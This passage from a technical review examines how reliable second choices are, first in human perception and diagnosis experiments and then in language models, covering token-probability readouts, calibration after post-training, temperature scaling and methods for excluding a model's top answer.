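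Intervals are harder to improve. In Pickhardt and Wallace's work, 38% to 48% of true values fell outside people's 98% intervals before feedback, and at least 30% still did afterwards. The largest gain in Lichtenstein's review came from an unusual format in which people expressed their knowledge as an imaginary sample. Someone estimating a proportion might say she knew about as much as if she had seen 12 successes in 20 trials. People found this very difficult at first, and half of the true values fell in the extreme tails of their distributions, but this dropped to 6% after several sessions with extensive feedback.

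Feedback on outcomes doesn't always improve calibration. One expert predicted the attendance at 175 films over more than a year and learned the result each time, yet his calibration improved only in the first few days. People don't naturally group their past forecasts by stated probability and count how many came true, so single outcomes teach them little about their calibration. Scoring them on seed questions does this counting for them, but a good score on percentiles doesn't show that an expert's second choice is better than a guess. Testing that takes a different kind of experiment.

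## How reliable people's second choices are

People's second choices are usually better than a random pick, but often worse than one would expect from their first choices. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on perception, where the researcher knows the right answer and can ask one person hundreds or thousands of similar questions.

### Seeing or guessing

The oldest of these experiments addressed a dispute about faint signals. Suppose a dim light flashes in one of four time intervals and an observer has to name the interval. According to high-threshold theory, either the flash crosses a sensory threshold and she sees it and answers correctly, or it gives her no information and she has to guess. A wrong answer then means she was guessing, so her second choice among the other three intervals should be right one time in three.

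In signal detection theory, by contrast, every interval produces some sensation because the senses are noisy, and the observer picks the interval with the strongest one. Sometimes the noise in an empty interval produces a stronger sensation than the flash does. The flash is still likely to have produced the second strongest, so the observer's second choice should be right more than one time in three.

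Swets, Tanner and Birdsall ran this test in 1961 and found second choices better than chance. But the simplest version of signal detection theory, which gives every sensation the same amount of noise, predicted even better ones, as Solomon (2007), in *Contrast discrimination*, recounts. Swets and his colleagues got a good fit by letting the noise grow with the signal:

σ = 1 + 0.25μ

Here μ is the average strength of the sensation and σ is its standard deviation, and an empty interval has μ = 0 and σ = 1. A noisier signal more often produces a sensation weak enough to rank third or fourth, which lowers the accuracy of second choices more than first choices. The 1961 data could also be explained by observers monitoring irrelevant sensory channels alongside the useful one, or by a real threshold low enough for noise to cross. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against the see-or-guess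 account, but it doesn't settle why second choices fell short of the simple prediction.

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Solomon flashed four striped patches at once and asked observers which had the highest contrast and which was the next most likely to have it. When the target was barely visible, two of three observers did about as well on their second choices as the 1961 theory predicts. The third observer was Solomon himself. His second choices looked like guesses, and he suggests he may have picked them more or less at random. Second choices tended to be more accurate when all the patches were easy to see. Solomon also cites an earlier experiment on detecting light in which only one of three observers beat chance.

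Touch gives a clearer result, at least for fairly strong signals. In *A critical experimental study of the classical tactile threshold theory*, Perez, Donoso and Medina (2010) had five people say which of three intervals contained a brief vibration at the fingertip. Their first choices were right 77.7% of the time. When the first choice was wrong, the second was right in 150 of 223 trials, or 67%, against 50% by chance. With weaker vibrations, second choices were right only 54.8% of the time on average. The published significance test for the weaker vibrations uses 536 correct second choices out of 932, but those numbers match the totals for both experiments combined. Removing the stronger vibrations leaves 386 out of 709. Chance would produce an excess over one half that large about one time in fifty, which is still evidence of an effect, but much weaker than the published figure of less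 than one in a thousand.

In one task, people's second choices were little better than chance. Yellott and Curnow (1967), in *Second choices in a visual span of apprehension task*, flashed 16 letters for 3 to 7 milliseconds. Exactly one of the letters was an S, a T or a U, and four students had to say which. About half of their first choices were right. When a first choice was wrong, the student picked between the other two letters and was right 51% to 54% of the time, against 50% by chance. No student's result differed significantly from chance. But all four were slightly above it, over roughly 2,400 second choices in total, so a small advantage is more likely than none.

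Yellott and Curnow contrast this with a 1960 experiment in which Bricker and Chapanis flashed whole words, and second and even later choices beat chance. Someone who catches a few letters of a word can rule out many other words, and those letters still help after a wrong first guess. In the 16-letter task, only catching the one critical letter helped. Second choices should therefore be more informative when the evidence narrows the possibilities without settling the answer, as a patient's symptoms often do.

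### The full distribution or only its peak

Second choices can beat chance and still not be accurate enough to rely on. Yeon and Rahnev (2020), in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives*, applied a stricter test by calculating how accurate people's second choices should be, given the same people's first choices. They compared two models of the information available to a person at the moment of decision. In the full-distribution model, which they call the population model, the person can use the strength of the evidence for every option. In the summary model, the person knows only which option has the strongest evidence and how strong that evidence is.

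Their third experiment tested second choices directly. Ten people each completed 3,000 trials over three days. On each trial they saw a seven-by-seven grid of symbols for half a second, followed by a patterned mask. One of six symbols appeared 14 times and the other five appeared seven times each, and they had to name the most common one. On about 40% of the trials they got wrong, they could choose again from the remaining five symbols.

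First answers were right 50.7% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing. To predict the second answers, Yeon and Rahnev assumed that each symbol produces a level of activity that varies randomly around an average, and that people name the symbol with the highest level. They set the averages to reproduce each person's first answers, including which symbols that person tended to confuse, and allowed for occasional lapses of attention. They simulated 100,000 trials for each set of averages. If people could use the full distribution, their second answer would be the symbol with the next highest activity, and it would be right 40.9% of the time.

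Second answers were right 29.6% of the time. All ten people did worse than the full-distribution model predicted but better than the 20% expected from choosing randomly among the remaining five symbols. This might seem to show that people keep a rough ranking of the symbols, which is less informative than the full distribution but better than random guessing.

Yeon and Rahnev offer an explanation that requires no ranking. A person who looks at the grid for half a second can easily remember one symbol at one location. If she is told that her first answer was wrong, she could name a remembered symbol that differs from it. Her wrong first answer fills seven of the 49 positions, which leaves 42. The correct symbol is the most common and fills 14 of those, so a symbol remembered at random from the 42 is right 14 ÷ 42, or 33.3%, of the time.

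This remembered-symbol model came closest to the observed accuracy and best accounted for which wrong symbols people chose. People may therefore have reached 29.6% without keeping a graded ranking of the alternatives. This is tentative because Yeon and Rahnev inferred the strategy from the pattern of answers, and people who kept a partial ranking on some trials and guessed on others could also average 29.6%. Their preregistered plan included only the two main models.

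In some blocks of trials in their other three experiments, people chose among all the options. In other blocks, the researchers waited until the display had disappeared, then offered a choice between the correct option and a randomly chosen wrong one. The two models' predictions differ when the option with the strongest evidence isn't one of the two offered. A person with the full distribution can still compare those two, but a person with only the summary has to guess.

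| Task | People | Accuracy with all options | Accuracy on the test | Full-distribution prediction | Summary prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four colours, then two offered | 32 | 69.2% | 78.0% | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Six symbols, then two offered | 10 | 50.5% | 71.6% | 77.5% | 70.1% |
| Six symbols, second answer after an error | 10 | 50.7% | 29.6% | 40.9% | 20.0% (random) or 33.3% (remembered symbol) |
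| Three directions of moving dots, then two offered | 11 | 77.4% | 83.7% | 85.9% | 83.1% |

The full-distribution prediction was too high every time. The summary model came closer on all three two-option tests, though it was slightly too high for colours and slightly too low for symbols. Yeon and Rahnev accept that this model is probably an oversimplification. People certainly knew that the display contained other colours, for example, but they seem to have lost information about how strong the evidence for each one was.

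The size of the shortfall depends on Yeon and Rahnev's assumption that every symbol has the same amount of noise. Swets and his colleagues had found in 1961 that equal noise makes predicted second choices too accurate. In a simplified calculation with no lapses and all symbols equally easy to recognise, first answers that are right 50.7% of the time imply second answers that are right about 44% of the time if noise is equal, but only about 37% if noise grows with the signal as in the 1961 formula. A similar drop of seven points would reduce Yeon and Rahnev's prediction from 40.9% to about 34%, almost the same as the remembered-symbol prediction. More than half of the apparent loss could then be due to noisy evidence instead of a discarded ranking. The observed accuracy would still be lower than predicted, but the case for the extreme summary model would be weaker than the table suggests.

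How researchers ask for the second choice may also matter. In the touch experiment and Solomon's experiment, people knew on every trial that they would have to give two choices in order. Solomon told two of his observers to pick the two highest contrasts, so that they would take the second choice seriously even when they felt sure of the first. In the letter and symbol experiments, where second choices did worse, people had to choose again only after an error. The tasks differ in too many other ways to show that this made the second choices worse, but the possibility is a reason to ask for a ranking at the outset.

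### Confidence and the runner-up

A person's confidence in her first choice can also carry information about her second. Li and Ma (2020), in *Confidence reports in decision-making with multiple alternatives violate the Bayesian confidence hypothesis*, tested whether confidence tracks the probability that the chosen answer is right, which is the natural assumption, or the gap between the best option and the next best.

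Experiments with two options can't show whether confidence follows the probability of the top answer or the gap between that probability and the second choice's. If the top answer has probability p, the other has 1 − p, so the gap is 2p − 1 and rises and falls with p. With three options, a higher probability can come with a smaller gap. Suppose one person gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.45, 0.275 and 0.275. The first person's answer is more likely to be right, but her gap is 0.05, while the second person's is 0.175. If confidence follows the gap, the second person will feel surer.

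Li and Ma showed people three clusters of coloured dots representing three groups of people, and a black dot representing one more person. Participants said which group that person belonged to and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Li and Ma varied the probabilities of all three answers by moving the clusters and the black dot. When two clusters were close together, confidence was lowest around their centres, and only the gap account reproduced this pattern. It also fitted the ratings better than accounts based on the probability of the chosen answer or on how evenly the probability was spread over all three groups. The gap account again fitted best in a further experiment in which participants learned the right answer after every trial, although its advantage over the probability account was smaller.

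Li and Ma suggest that people may be reporting how sure they are that they made the best available choice, rather than how likely that choice is to be right. A doctor who gives one disease a 45% chance and no other more than 10% may feel confident in her diagnosis, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right. A facilitator who treats her confidence as a probability would overestimate her accuracy.

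Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *A novel behavioral paradigm reveals the nature of confidence computation*, compared the gap account with two alternatives. One was again that confidence follows the probability of being right, and the other was that it follows only the strength of the evidence for the chosen colour. People saw a cloud of red, green and blue dots, named the most common colour and rated their confidence. The gap account fitted better than the chosen-colour account for all 40 people in two experiments. It fitted better than the probability account for 17 of 25 people in one experiment and 11 of 15 in the other.

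In one of their comparisons, people were more accurate but less confident with 98, 72 and 72 dots of the three colours than with 98, 84 and 48. The gap account can still explain this, even though the lead over the next colour was 26 dots rather than 14, because the gap is between noisy impressions of the numbers, and two equal rivals give two chances for one of them to seem close to the winner. Increasing all three numbers in the same proportion also raised confidence considerably but hardly changed accuracy. This would be expected if people respond to the absolute difference in evidence, which grows with the numbers, and not to a difference in probability.

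These findings are hard to reconcile with the extreme summary model, in which people keep no information about the runner-up. Yeon and Rahnev had suggested that confidence could come from the strength of the winning option, but Xue and colleagues found that this account fit worst. One possible explanation is that people keep the gap between the top two options as a single number. They may then sense that the decision was close without remembering which option came second. If so, low confidence would be a good reason to look for alternatives, but a person's own second choice might be a poor guide to which one to consider. Testing this would require confidence ratings and second choices from the same people on the same trials.

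### Ranked diagnoses

Doctors rank alternatives when they make a differential diagnosis, which is a list of the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms, usually with the most likely first. In one comparison, rheumatologists put the right diagnosis first in 42 of 132 cases (32%) and among their top three in 55 (42%). Their second or third choice was therefore right in 13 of the 90 cases where their first was wrong, or about 14%.

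Those 13 rescues are useful to patients, but they don't show whether the doctors' rankings were good. A chance rate for comparison is hard to define when a doctor can name any disease, though a random pick from a textbook would almost never be right. The counts also don't include probabilities, which would show how many rescues the doctors expected. If the cases contained too little information to separate several similar diseases, even a perfect ranking would have rescued only some of the misses. With 90 misses, the true rescue rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 23%.

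A top-three figure also doesn't show how often the second and third choices were each right. If 12 of the 13 additional correct diagnoses were second choices, the order of the list was informative. If they were split about equally between second and third choices, the doctors had picked out plausible diseases without being able to rank them. Reporters A and B in the earlier example differ in this way, and only separate counts for each position on the list can show it.

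### What carries over to experts and models

Most of this evidence concerns perception and diagnosis, not formal expert elicitation. The perception experiments used mainly students, who saw a display for a fraction of a second and could not look again. An expert on a panel can reason, consult her notes and revise her answer, and she may keep in mind alternatives that a student loses when the display disappears. Her questions also aren't about something shown on a screen. Seed questions about quantities don't ask for a second choice, so there is little basis for estimating how much a panel member's second hypothesis is worth, or even for assuming that the shortfall in perception applies to her. The experiments do show that a person's ranking can beat chance without accurately reflecting their evidence, just as a stated interval can contain real knowledge and still be too narrow.

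The method carries over better than the numbers. An analyst can combine second-choice accuracy and its two benchmarks, chance and the full distribution's prediction, into the share of the predicted advantage that the second answers achieved:

share = (observed − chance) ÷ (predicted − chance)

For the six symbols, the share is (29.6 − 20) ÷ (40.9 − 20), or 46%. A share near 0% means the second answers are no better than guesses, and a share near 100% means they are as good as the distribution implies. The result depends heavily on the predicted accuracy. If growing noise reduced that prediction from 40.9% to 34%, the share would rise to about 69% with no change in anyone's answers.

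The test needs fewer assumptions when applied to a language model. Yeon and Rahnev had to infer a distribution from people's first answers, but a model's probabilities can often be read or requested, and they give the predicted accuracy directly. As the remembered-symbol strategy suggests, a second answer can beat chance through a shortcut, such as always naming the most common remaining diagnosis. An analyst should therefore also check how well that shortcut would do on the same questions.

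## Reading probabilities from the model's output layer

The most direct way to get a language model's distribution over answers is to read the token probabilities from its output layer. This works best when the answer is a single token from a short list.

### Listed options and free answers

*Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) sets out the procedure for a multiple-choice question. The analyst labels each option with a single token, such as A, B, C or D, and ends the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:". The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, called a logit. The analyst keeps the scores of the K labels and converts them to probabilities:

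P(option i) = exp(zᵢ) ÷ [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K)]

Suppose the model gives 0.45 to A, 0.20 to B, 0.15 to C, 0.10 to D and 0.10 to tokens that are not labels. The formula divides each label's probability by the labels' total, 0.90, which gives 0.50, 0.22, 0.17 and 0.11. These sum to one, so a correct answer missing from the list gets zero probability, however little confidence the model had in the listed options.

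For a free-form answer, the analyst multiplies the token probabilities of each candidate, as described earlier, and includes the probability that the answer ends there. The analyst has to write out every candidate in advance, so this method gives probabilities only for answers the analyst has already thought of.

Researchers who want a confidence score often replace the product with an average, the lowest token probability or the first token's probability alone. In a personal blog post, *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, Sneiderman (2026) compared five such formulas on the same data and found that the choice changed a model's ECE by 0.15 to 0.29.

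### Competing wordings

*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named the problem seen earlier with paracetamol and acetaminophen, where several wordings of one answer split its probability. A multiple-choice question usually lists only one of those wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the competition by subtracting the probability of each option's listed wording from the total probability of all its wordings, then adding up the differences across options.

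The same paper shows that the problem can't change the top answer if all unlisted strings together have less probability than the gap between the top two options. The runner-up would still be behind even if it received all of that probability. Suppose the options in the example above were single words instead of letters. The unlisted 0.10 is smaller than the gap of 0.25 between the first two, so the top answer is safe. The order of the alternatives is less secure because the gap between the second and third is only 0.05. If more than half of the unlisted probability belonged to other wordings of the third option, that option would really be second.

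Holtzman and colleagues corrected for how common each option is in general by dividing its probability given the question by its probability given only the type of task. This improved accuracy on a range of multiple-choice tests with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The corrected scores are ratios, so they rank the options but don't give the probability of each one.

### Letters, order and hidden tokens

Letter labels mostly keep different wordings of an answer from competing for probability, but models can favour a letter or a position regardless of the option it stands for. Suppose a model would favour option X over option Y by odds of 1.5 to 1 without this bias, and the bias doubles the odds of whichever option is labelled A. With X as A, the odds are 3 to 1 and X gets a probability of 0.75. With X as B, the odds are 0.75 to 1 and X gets 0.43, so Y becomes the top answer. Multiplying the two odds and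 taking the square root gives 1.5 again. This cancels the bias exactly only if the bias multiplies the odds by the same factor each time. Four options have 24 orders, but four rotations are enough to put every option in every position once.

Many interfaces also hide most of the distribution. OpenAI's shows at most 20 tokens per position from a vocabulary of over 200,000, and some other companies' interfaces show none. Sneiderman ran four models on his own hardware, recorded about 99,000 tokens per position, and then shortened the lists. On multiple-choice questions, five tokens gave the same calibration error as the full list. In open-ended text, cutting the list to 20 tokens removed more than 1% of the probability at about one position in five. Calibration mostly reflects the top answer, so even on multiple-choice questions a short list can omit an unlikely option. The analyst then knows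 only that the option's probability is no higher than the lowest one shown. Recording it as zero would make the log loss infinite whenever that option was right.

### After a written chain of reasoning

Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and this makes the final token's probability nearly useless as a measure of doubt. Once the chain has concluded that the answer is B, the model has only to repeat its conclusion. The probability an analyst wants is an average over all the chains r that the model might have written:

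P(a | q) = Σ P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

If 60% of a model's chains of thought end in answer A and 40% end in B, the probability of A is about 0.60. But at the last step of any one chain, the output layer will give something like 0.99 for A or 0.99 for B. The uncertainty is in which chain the model writes, so measuring it requires sampling many chains. An analyst could instead ask for an immediate answer, but the probabilities would then describe the model's answers without reasoning.

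Measurements along the chain of thought fit this account. *TERMINATOR* (2026) found that confidence consistently spikes where the final answer first appears. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) examined the words "answer is" and what follows them, and found that reasoning concentrates probability on fewer next tokens.

Averaging token probabilities over the whole chain doesn't solve the problem. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Probability Is Not Enough*, tested eight models on four sets of mathematics problems. Three scores of this kind had average calibration errors between 32.7% and 42.4%, compared with 13.0% for a score that counts the tokens on which two models strongly disagree. These figures are better for comparing methods than for judging how overconfident a model is. One score's error for Qwen2.5-7B was about 43% both on a set where the model was right 76% of the time and on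 one where it was right 13%. A score that is high everywhere should have a much larger error on the harder set, so the researchers may have balanced right and wrong answers before measuring.

### A shortcut with an "other" category

Qiu, Hakso and colleagues (2026), in *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing*, needed a cheap way to compare a model's answer distribution with the answers that a group of people had given. Their shortcut takes the probability of each answer's first token and checks whether the model would go on to complete that answer:

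P(answer) ≈ P(first token) × c

The check c is 1 if each later token of the answer is the model's most probable token at that position, and 0 otherwise. All remaining probability goes into an "other" category.

Suppose the answers for a patient with abdominal pain are "appendicitis", "kidney stone" and "bowel obstruction", and their first tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The model would complete the first two as listed, so they keep their probabilities. After "bowel" it would write "disease", so "bowel obstruction" gets zero and its 0.1 is added to the remaining 0.1, giving "other" a probability of 0.2. This takes one pass through the model for the first tokens and one more for each answer, instead of a hundred or so complete replies. Without a list of answers, the analyst can discover alternatives by taking the most probable first tokens and letting the model complete each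 one greedily.

The shortcut is inaccurate when the model is unsure how to continue. If "kidney" has a probability of 0.3 and the most probable next token, "stone", has a probability of only 0.55, the probability of "kidney stone" is at most 0.165, but the shortcut gives 0.3. It gives every other continuation a probability of zero, even a close second. It also can't separate answers that share a first token, such as "red car" and "red bus", so it adds their probabilities together.

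Qiu and colleagues checked the shortcut against 100 sampled answers to each of 1,000 questions, for each of six models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two methods' average agreement with the human answers differed by 0.002 to 0.024. But the researchers had trained these edited models to complete each answer with near certainty, which is the condition under which the shortcut is exact. Their other results suggest that the shortcut is less reliable for unedited models. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B's agreement with the intended distributions was 0.17 by the shortcut and 0.02 by the full product. The full product is safer for an ordinary model when the candidate answers are known.

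The "other" category keeps the leftover probability that rescaling removes. The analyst calculates it by subtracting the listed answers' probabilities from one, so nobody has to recall the missing answers, as the mechanics with the shortened fault tree had to recall the missing causes. The category also includes the probability of other wordings of the listed answers and of openings such as "The", so it doesn't equal the probability that the correct answer is missing from the list.

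### Whether lower ranks carry information

A model assigns probabilities to thousands of tokens below its top choice, and these might be little more than noise. Li, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this rank by rank in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*. They gave a small Qwen2.5 model worked solutions to school mathematics problems and recorded, at each step, the model's ranking of the solution's actual next token. They then sorted the steps by the top token's probability.

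When that probability was above 0.8, the top token was correct 90.7% of the time and the second 3.9% of the time. Most of this drop is unavoidable, because the other tokens could be correct only in the remaining 9.3% of cases. The second token was correct in about 42% of those cases, while a random pick from the rest of the vocabulary would almost never be correct. An alternative can therefore be highly informative even if it is wrong 96% of the time.

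Correctness also rose steadily with probability. When Li and colleagues plotted the average correctness c of each rank and confidence group against its average probability p, the points lay close to a line on logarithmic scales:

log c ≈ A + B × log p

The constants A and B are estimated from the data, and would be 0 and 1 if calibration were perfect. The line fitted larger models less well. Li and colleagues used such estimates to stop a half-billion-parameter model from sampling tokens with an expected correctness below 5%. The model's accuracy by majority vote over 32 solutions rose from 38.6% to 47.1%, which suggests that unlikely tokens mostly caused errors in its reasoning.

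These results concern the ranking of tokens rather than answers. A token counts as wrong if it differs from the one in the reference solution, even when it begins an equally good sentence, and a second-ranked token may lead to the same final answer as the first. The results show that the ranking contains information about the next token. This makes it plausible that a second-ranked diagnosis or date is better than a guess, but doesn't establish it.

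In *Looking Beyond the Top-1*, Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues (2024) studied how the ranking of tokens forms inside GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and an analyst can convert the numbers after any layer into a provisional ranking of tokens. The researchers did this for 60,000 tokens of news text and recorded the layer after which each token kept its final rank. On average, the top token settled first, the second in a later layer, the third later still, and so on.

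Second tokens that settled earlier were more often right. When the top token was wrong, the second was right 31.99% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the end, and 17.14% of the time if it settled only at the last layer. Lioubashevski and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model had done more meaningful work on the tokens that settled early. Second tokens may also settle early in passages where the next word is easier to predict. The comparison doesn't control for this, or for the second token's own probability, which might be enough to explain the difference.

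The order in which tokens settle is weak evidence of knowledge, because Lioubashevski and colleagues found the same order, down to the fourth token, in an untrained copy of GPT-2 XL with random weights. The order seems to come from the architecture. The accuracy gap must depend on training, since a network with random weights has no information about the next word, but orderly settling alone can't explain the gap.

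### What post-training does to the probabilities

Developers first train a model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then adjust it with human feedback or rewards for correct answers, a stage called post-training. Nearly every model the public uses has gone through post-training, which usually makes the token probabilities less reliable.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why base models tend to be calibrated. Their training minimises the log loss on the next token, which is a strictly proper scoring rule. If a model's answers were right only 60% of the time when it gave them a probability of 70%, it could reduce its loss by lowering those probabilities, and training should find such an easy improvement. The argument extends from tokens to the meanings of whole answers, provided the model can predict, before it starts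 writing, how likely it is to give each answer. In tests on four datasets with models of up to 70 billion parameters, base models that answered in a word or a sentence were reliably calibrated. Base models that reasoned first were not, and neither were post-trained models, since rewarding good answers provides no comparable incentive for calibration.

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the change on 22,267 factual questions with five pairs of base and post-trained models. They defined an answer's confidence as the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The table gives their calibration errors and their counts of wrong answers with at least 95% confidence. The share of all answers at that confidence level that were right follows from their counts.

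| Model | Confident errors, base → post-trained | Confident answers that were right | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.097 → 0.378 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.042 → 0.400 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.018 → 0.262 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.017 → 0.264 |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 0.066 → 0.371 |

After post-training, confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common, partly because the models were confident far more often, including when they were right. The share of confident answers that were right, a fairer measure of the damage, fell by 7 to 23 percentage points.

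When Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the base models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base versions. This effect of the changed weights accounts for 51% of the total increase in Mistral-7B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 15% in LLaMA-3-8B. The chat format in which post-trained models receive questions explains the rest, so the figures give only weak support to Huang and colleagues' claim that most of the increase comes from the weights. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also partly blames the conversation format, since post-trained models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

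Post-training can also make a reading depend more on how the question is phrased. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a question changed the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. A single reading from a chat model may therefore reflect the phrasing as much as the question, so averaging over several phrasings is sensible.

### Temperature scaling

Huang and colleagues found that confident errors involve unusually large gaps between the leading logits in the model's last layers. If post-training simply stretched all the gaps by the same factor, an analyst could shrink them again. Temperature scaling does this by dividing every logit by a number T before converting the logits to probabilities, which is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

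P_T(option i) = Pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σ Pⱼ^(1/T)

The analyst chooses the T that gives the best score on questions with known answers, which serve as seed questions for the model. With T = 2, probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 become 0.647, 0.167, 0.118 and 0.068. Rescaling never changes the order of the answers, so the first and second choices are correct as often as before. It can make the alternatives' probabilities better calibrated, because it changes the implied chance that the second choice is correct when the first is wrong. In this example, that chance falls from 60% (0.06 ÷ 0.10) to about 47% (0.167 ÷ 0.353).

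Calibration tests usually include only the right answer to each question. In *Intern-Decision*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) instead wrote 96 cases about chance events, such as rolling a die, for which they could calculate the correct probability of every option. The cases cover 48 situations, each with the options in two orders. They read the option probabilities from a four-billion-parameter model they had trained to choose from lists, using a temperature of 1.99 they had fitted on other data.

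Scaling reduced the expected Brier score from 0.628 to 0.550 and the calibration error from 0.213 to 0.089, while every top answer stayed the same. The improvement appeared in all six categories of cases. The Brier score can't reach zero here because the outcomes are random, and a perfect report on a fair die scores 0.833. The pooled scores don't show how much reversing the options moved the probabilities. The cases test whether a model can work out stated odds, not whether it knows how far to trust its own memory.

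One temperature can't suit every question. In one case, the Monty Hall problem, a host who knows where the prize is opens an empty door, leaving the player's first choice with a probability of 1/3 and the other door with 2/3. The unscaled model gave 0.349 and 0.651, which is nearly correct. Temperature scaling changed these to 0.422 and 0.578, flattening a distribution that had not been overconfident.

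Changing the temperature also cannot correct a wrong ranking of answers. Qiu and colleagues tried temperature scaling on questions their models answered wrongly and found no improvement, partly because the ranking was wrong.

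## Removing the top answer and asking again

A direct way to test whether a model's second choice is any good is to make its top answer unavailable and see what replaces it. Temperature scaling can't test this, because it never changes which answer comes second. Yeon and Rahnev ran the removal test on people, whose second answers beat chance but were less accurate than their first answers implied. There are several ways to remove a language model's top answer, and some of them change much more than which answers are available.

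### The exclusion formula

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. If the first option, A, becomes unavailable and nothing else changes, the other probabilities keep their proportions and grow until they sum to one:

P(B given not A) = P(B) ÷ [1 − P(A)]

Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.6 and three others 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Removing the top answer leaves a total of 0.4, so each remaining probability is divided by 0.4. The 0.2 becomes 0.5, and each 0.1 becomes 0.25. If the original probabilities were calibrated, the second choice should be right half the time when the first is wrong.

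For beliefs about which single answer is right, this is the ordinary rule of conditional probability, and any coherent set of beliefs obeys it. For choices it is an assumption, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated in 1959 as his choice axiom. Let T be the full list of options and S a shorter list taken from it. The axiom is

P_T(x) = P_S(x) × P_T(S)

where P_T(x) is the probability of choosing x from the full list, P_S(x) is the probability of choosing it from the shorter one, and P_T(S) is the probability that a choice from the full list falls somewhere in S. If S is everything except A, rearranging the axiom gives the formula above. An equivalent statement is that the ratio between two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is in the list.

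The axiom tends to fail when some options resemble each other. Suppose a model recommends ibuprofen with probability 0.5, paracetamol with 0.3 and naproxen with 0.2. Without ibuprofen, the formula gives paracetamol 0.6 and naproxen 0.4. But naproxen belongs to the same class of drugs as ibuprofen, so it might gain all of ibuprofen's probability, which would give naproxen 0.7 and leave paracetamol at 0.3.

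The formula is also sensitive to small errors when the model is very confident in its first answer. If the probabilities are 0.97, 0.015, 0.010 and 0.005, the formula gives 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17 after the top answer is removed. Moving half a percentage point from the second option to the third in the original probabilities would reverse their order, and few readings of a model's output are that precise.

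### Four ways to remove an answer

An analyst can block an answer without changing the prompt by setting the logits of its tokens to minus infinity, which gives them a probability of zero. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) includes a version of this for multiple-choice questions, in which the model's second answer must be one of the three letters it did not pick the first time. If the prompt is unchanged, the other logits are too, so the remaining probabilities keep their proportions and are scaled up to sum to one. Blocking a one-token answer therefore adds no information to what the output layer already showed, and is useful mainly when an interface allows blocking but hides the probabilities.

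Longer answers are harder to block because the model can give the same answer in different words. In the earlier headache example, "paracetamol" and "acetaminophen" each had a probability of 0.25. Blocking only "paracetamol" leaves the same drug with a third of the remaining probability (0.25 ÷ 0.75) under its other name.

Blocking an answer partway through causes a less obvious error. Suppose a model starts its diagnosis with "kidney" 30% of the time and then continues with "stone" 55% of the time. If the analyst blocks "stone" after "kidney", the model still starts with "kidney" 30% of the time but finishes with another word, such as "infection". The other kidney diagnoses then get 0.30 between them, when the formula would give them only 0.135 ÷ 0.835, or about 0.16. Blocking "kidney" itself would remove all the kidney diagnoses. After a written chain of reasoning, nearly all the probability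 is on one token, so if the analyst blocks that token, the model samples from the last percent or so. To exclude the top answer properly, the analyst would have to discard every chain that ends in it and keep the rest, which is a form of resampling.

Deleting the top answer is only possible when the question lists options, and it changes the prompt. The model computes every probability again with three options, so the formula only predicts the new probabilities and can be wrong. Deleting option B also turns C into B and D into C, which may change the answer if the model favours certain letters or positions. Replacing the deleted option with a meaningless string keeps the others in place but leaves an odd item in the list.

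For open questions, the analyst can ask the model for a different answer, for example "name a cause other than appendicitis". Including the word "appendicitis" in the prompt may itself affect the probabilities of related diagnoses. The model can also ignore the instruction or give a synonym for appendicitis. When only one answer can be correct, the request can also suggest that appendicitis was wrong, which is not a problem when several answers are correct.

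The remaining method makes that hint explicit by telling the model that its first answer was wrong. This method is the easiest to use in a conversation, but its results are the hardest to interpret, for reasons the deletion experiments make clearer.

### How well the formula predicts the new probabilities

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) compares the formula's predictions with the probabilities that three models assign to the items left in a list after one is removed. Each question had two or more correct items. The researchers removed the correct item with the highest probability and asked the model again with the shorter list. The table shows the average probability of the next correct item, first as the formula predicted it and then as the model assigned it.

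| Test | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaTool (software tools) | 0.77 → 0.72 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.40 → 0.49 |
| HotpotQA (general knowledge) | 0.80 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.60 |
| ECtHR (human rights cases) | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.70 → 0.67 | 0.59 → 0.68 |

The formula is a fair guide, with an average error of 0.06. Its estimates were too high for Jev and Liquid d1 on all three tests, by as much as 0.13, and too low by 0.09 for GPT-6 Luna Decisions on two of them. These are averages over many questions, so errors in opposite directions may have cancelled out, and the formula could be much less accurate for a single question. The comparison also leaves out questions where the remaining items had a combined probability below 0.1, which is where the formula is least reliable.

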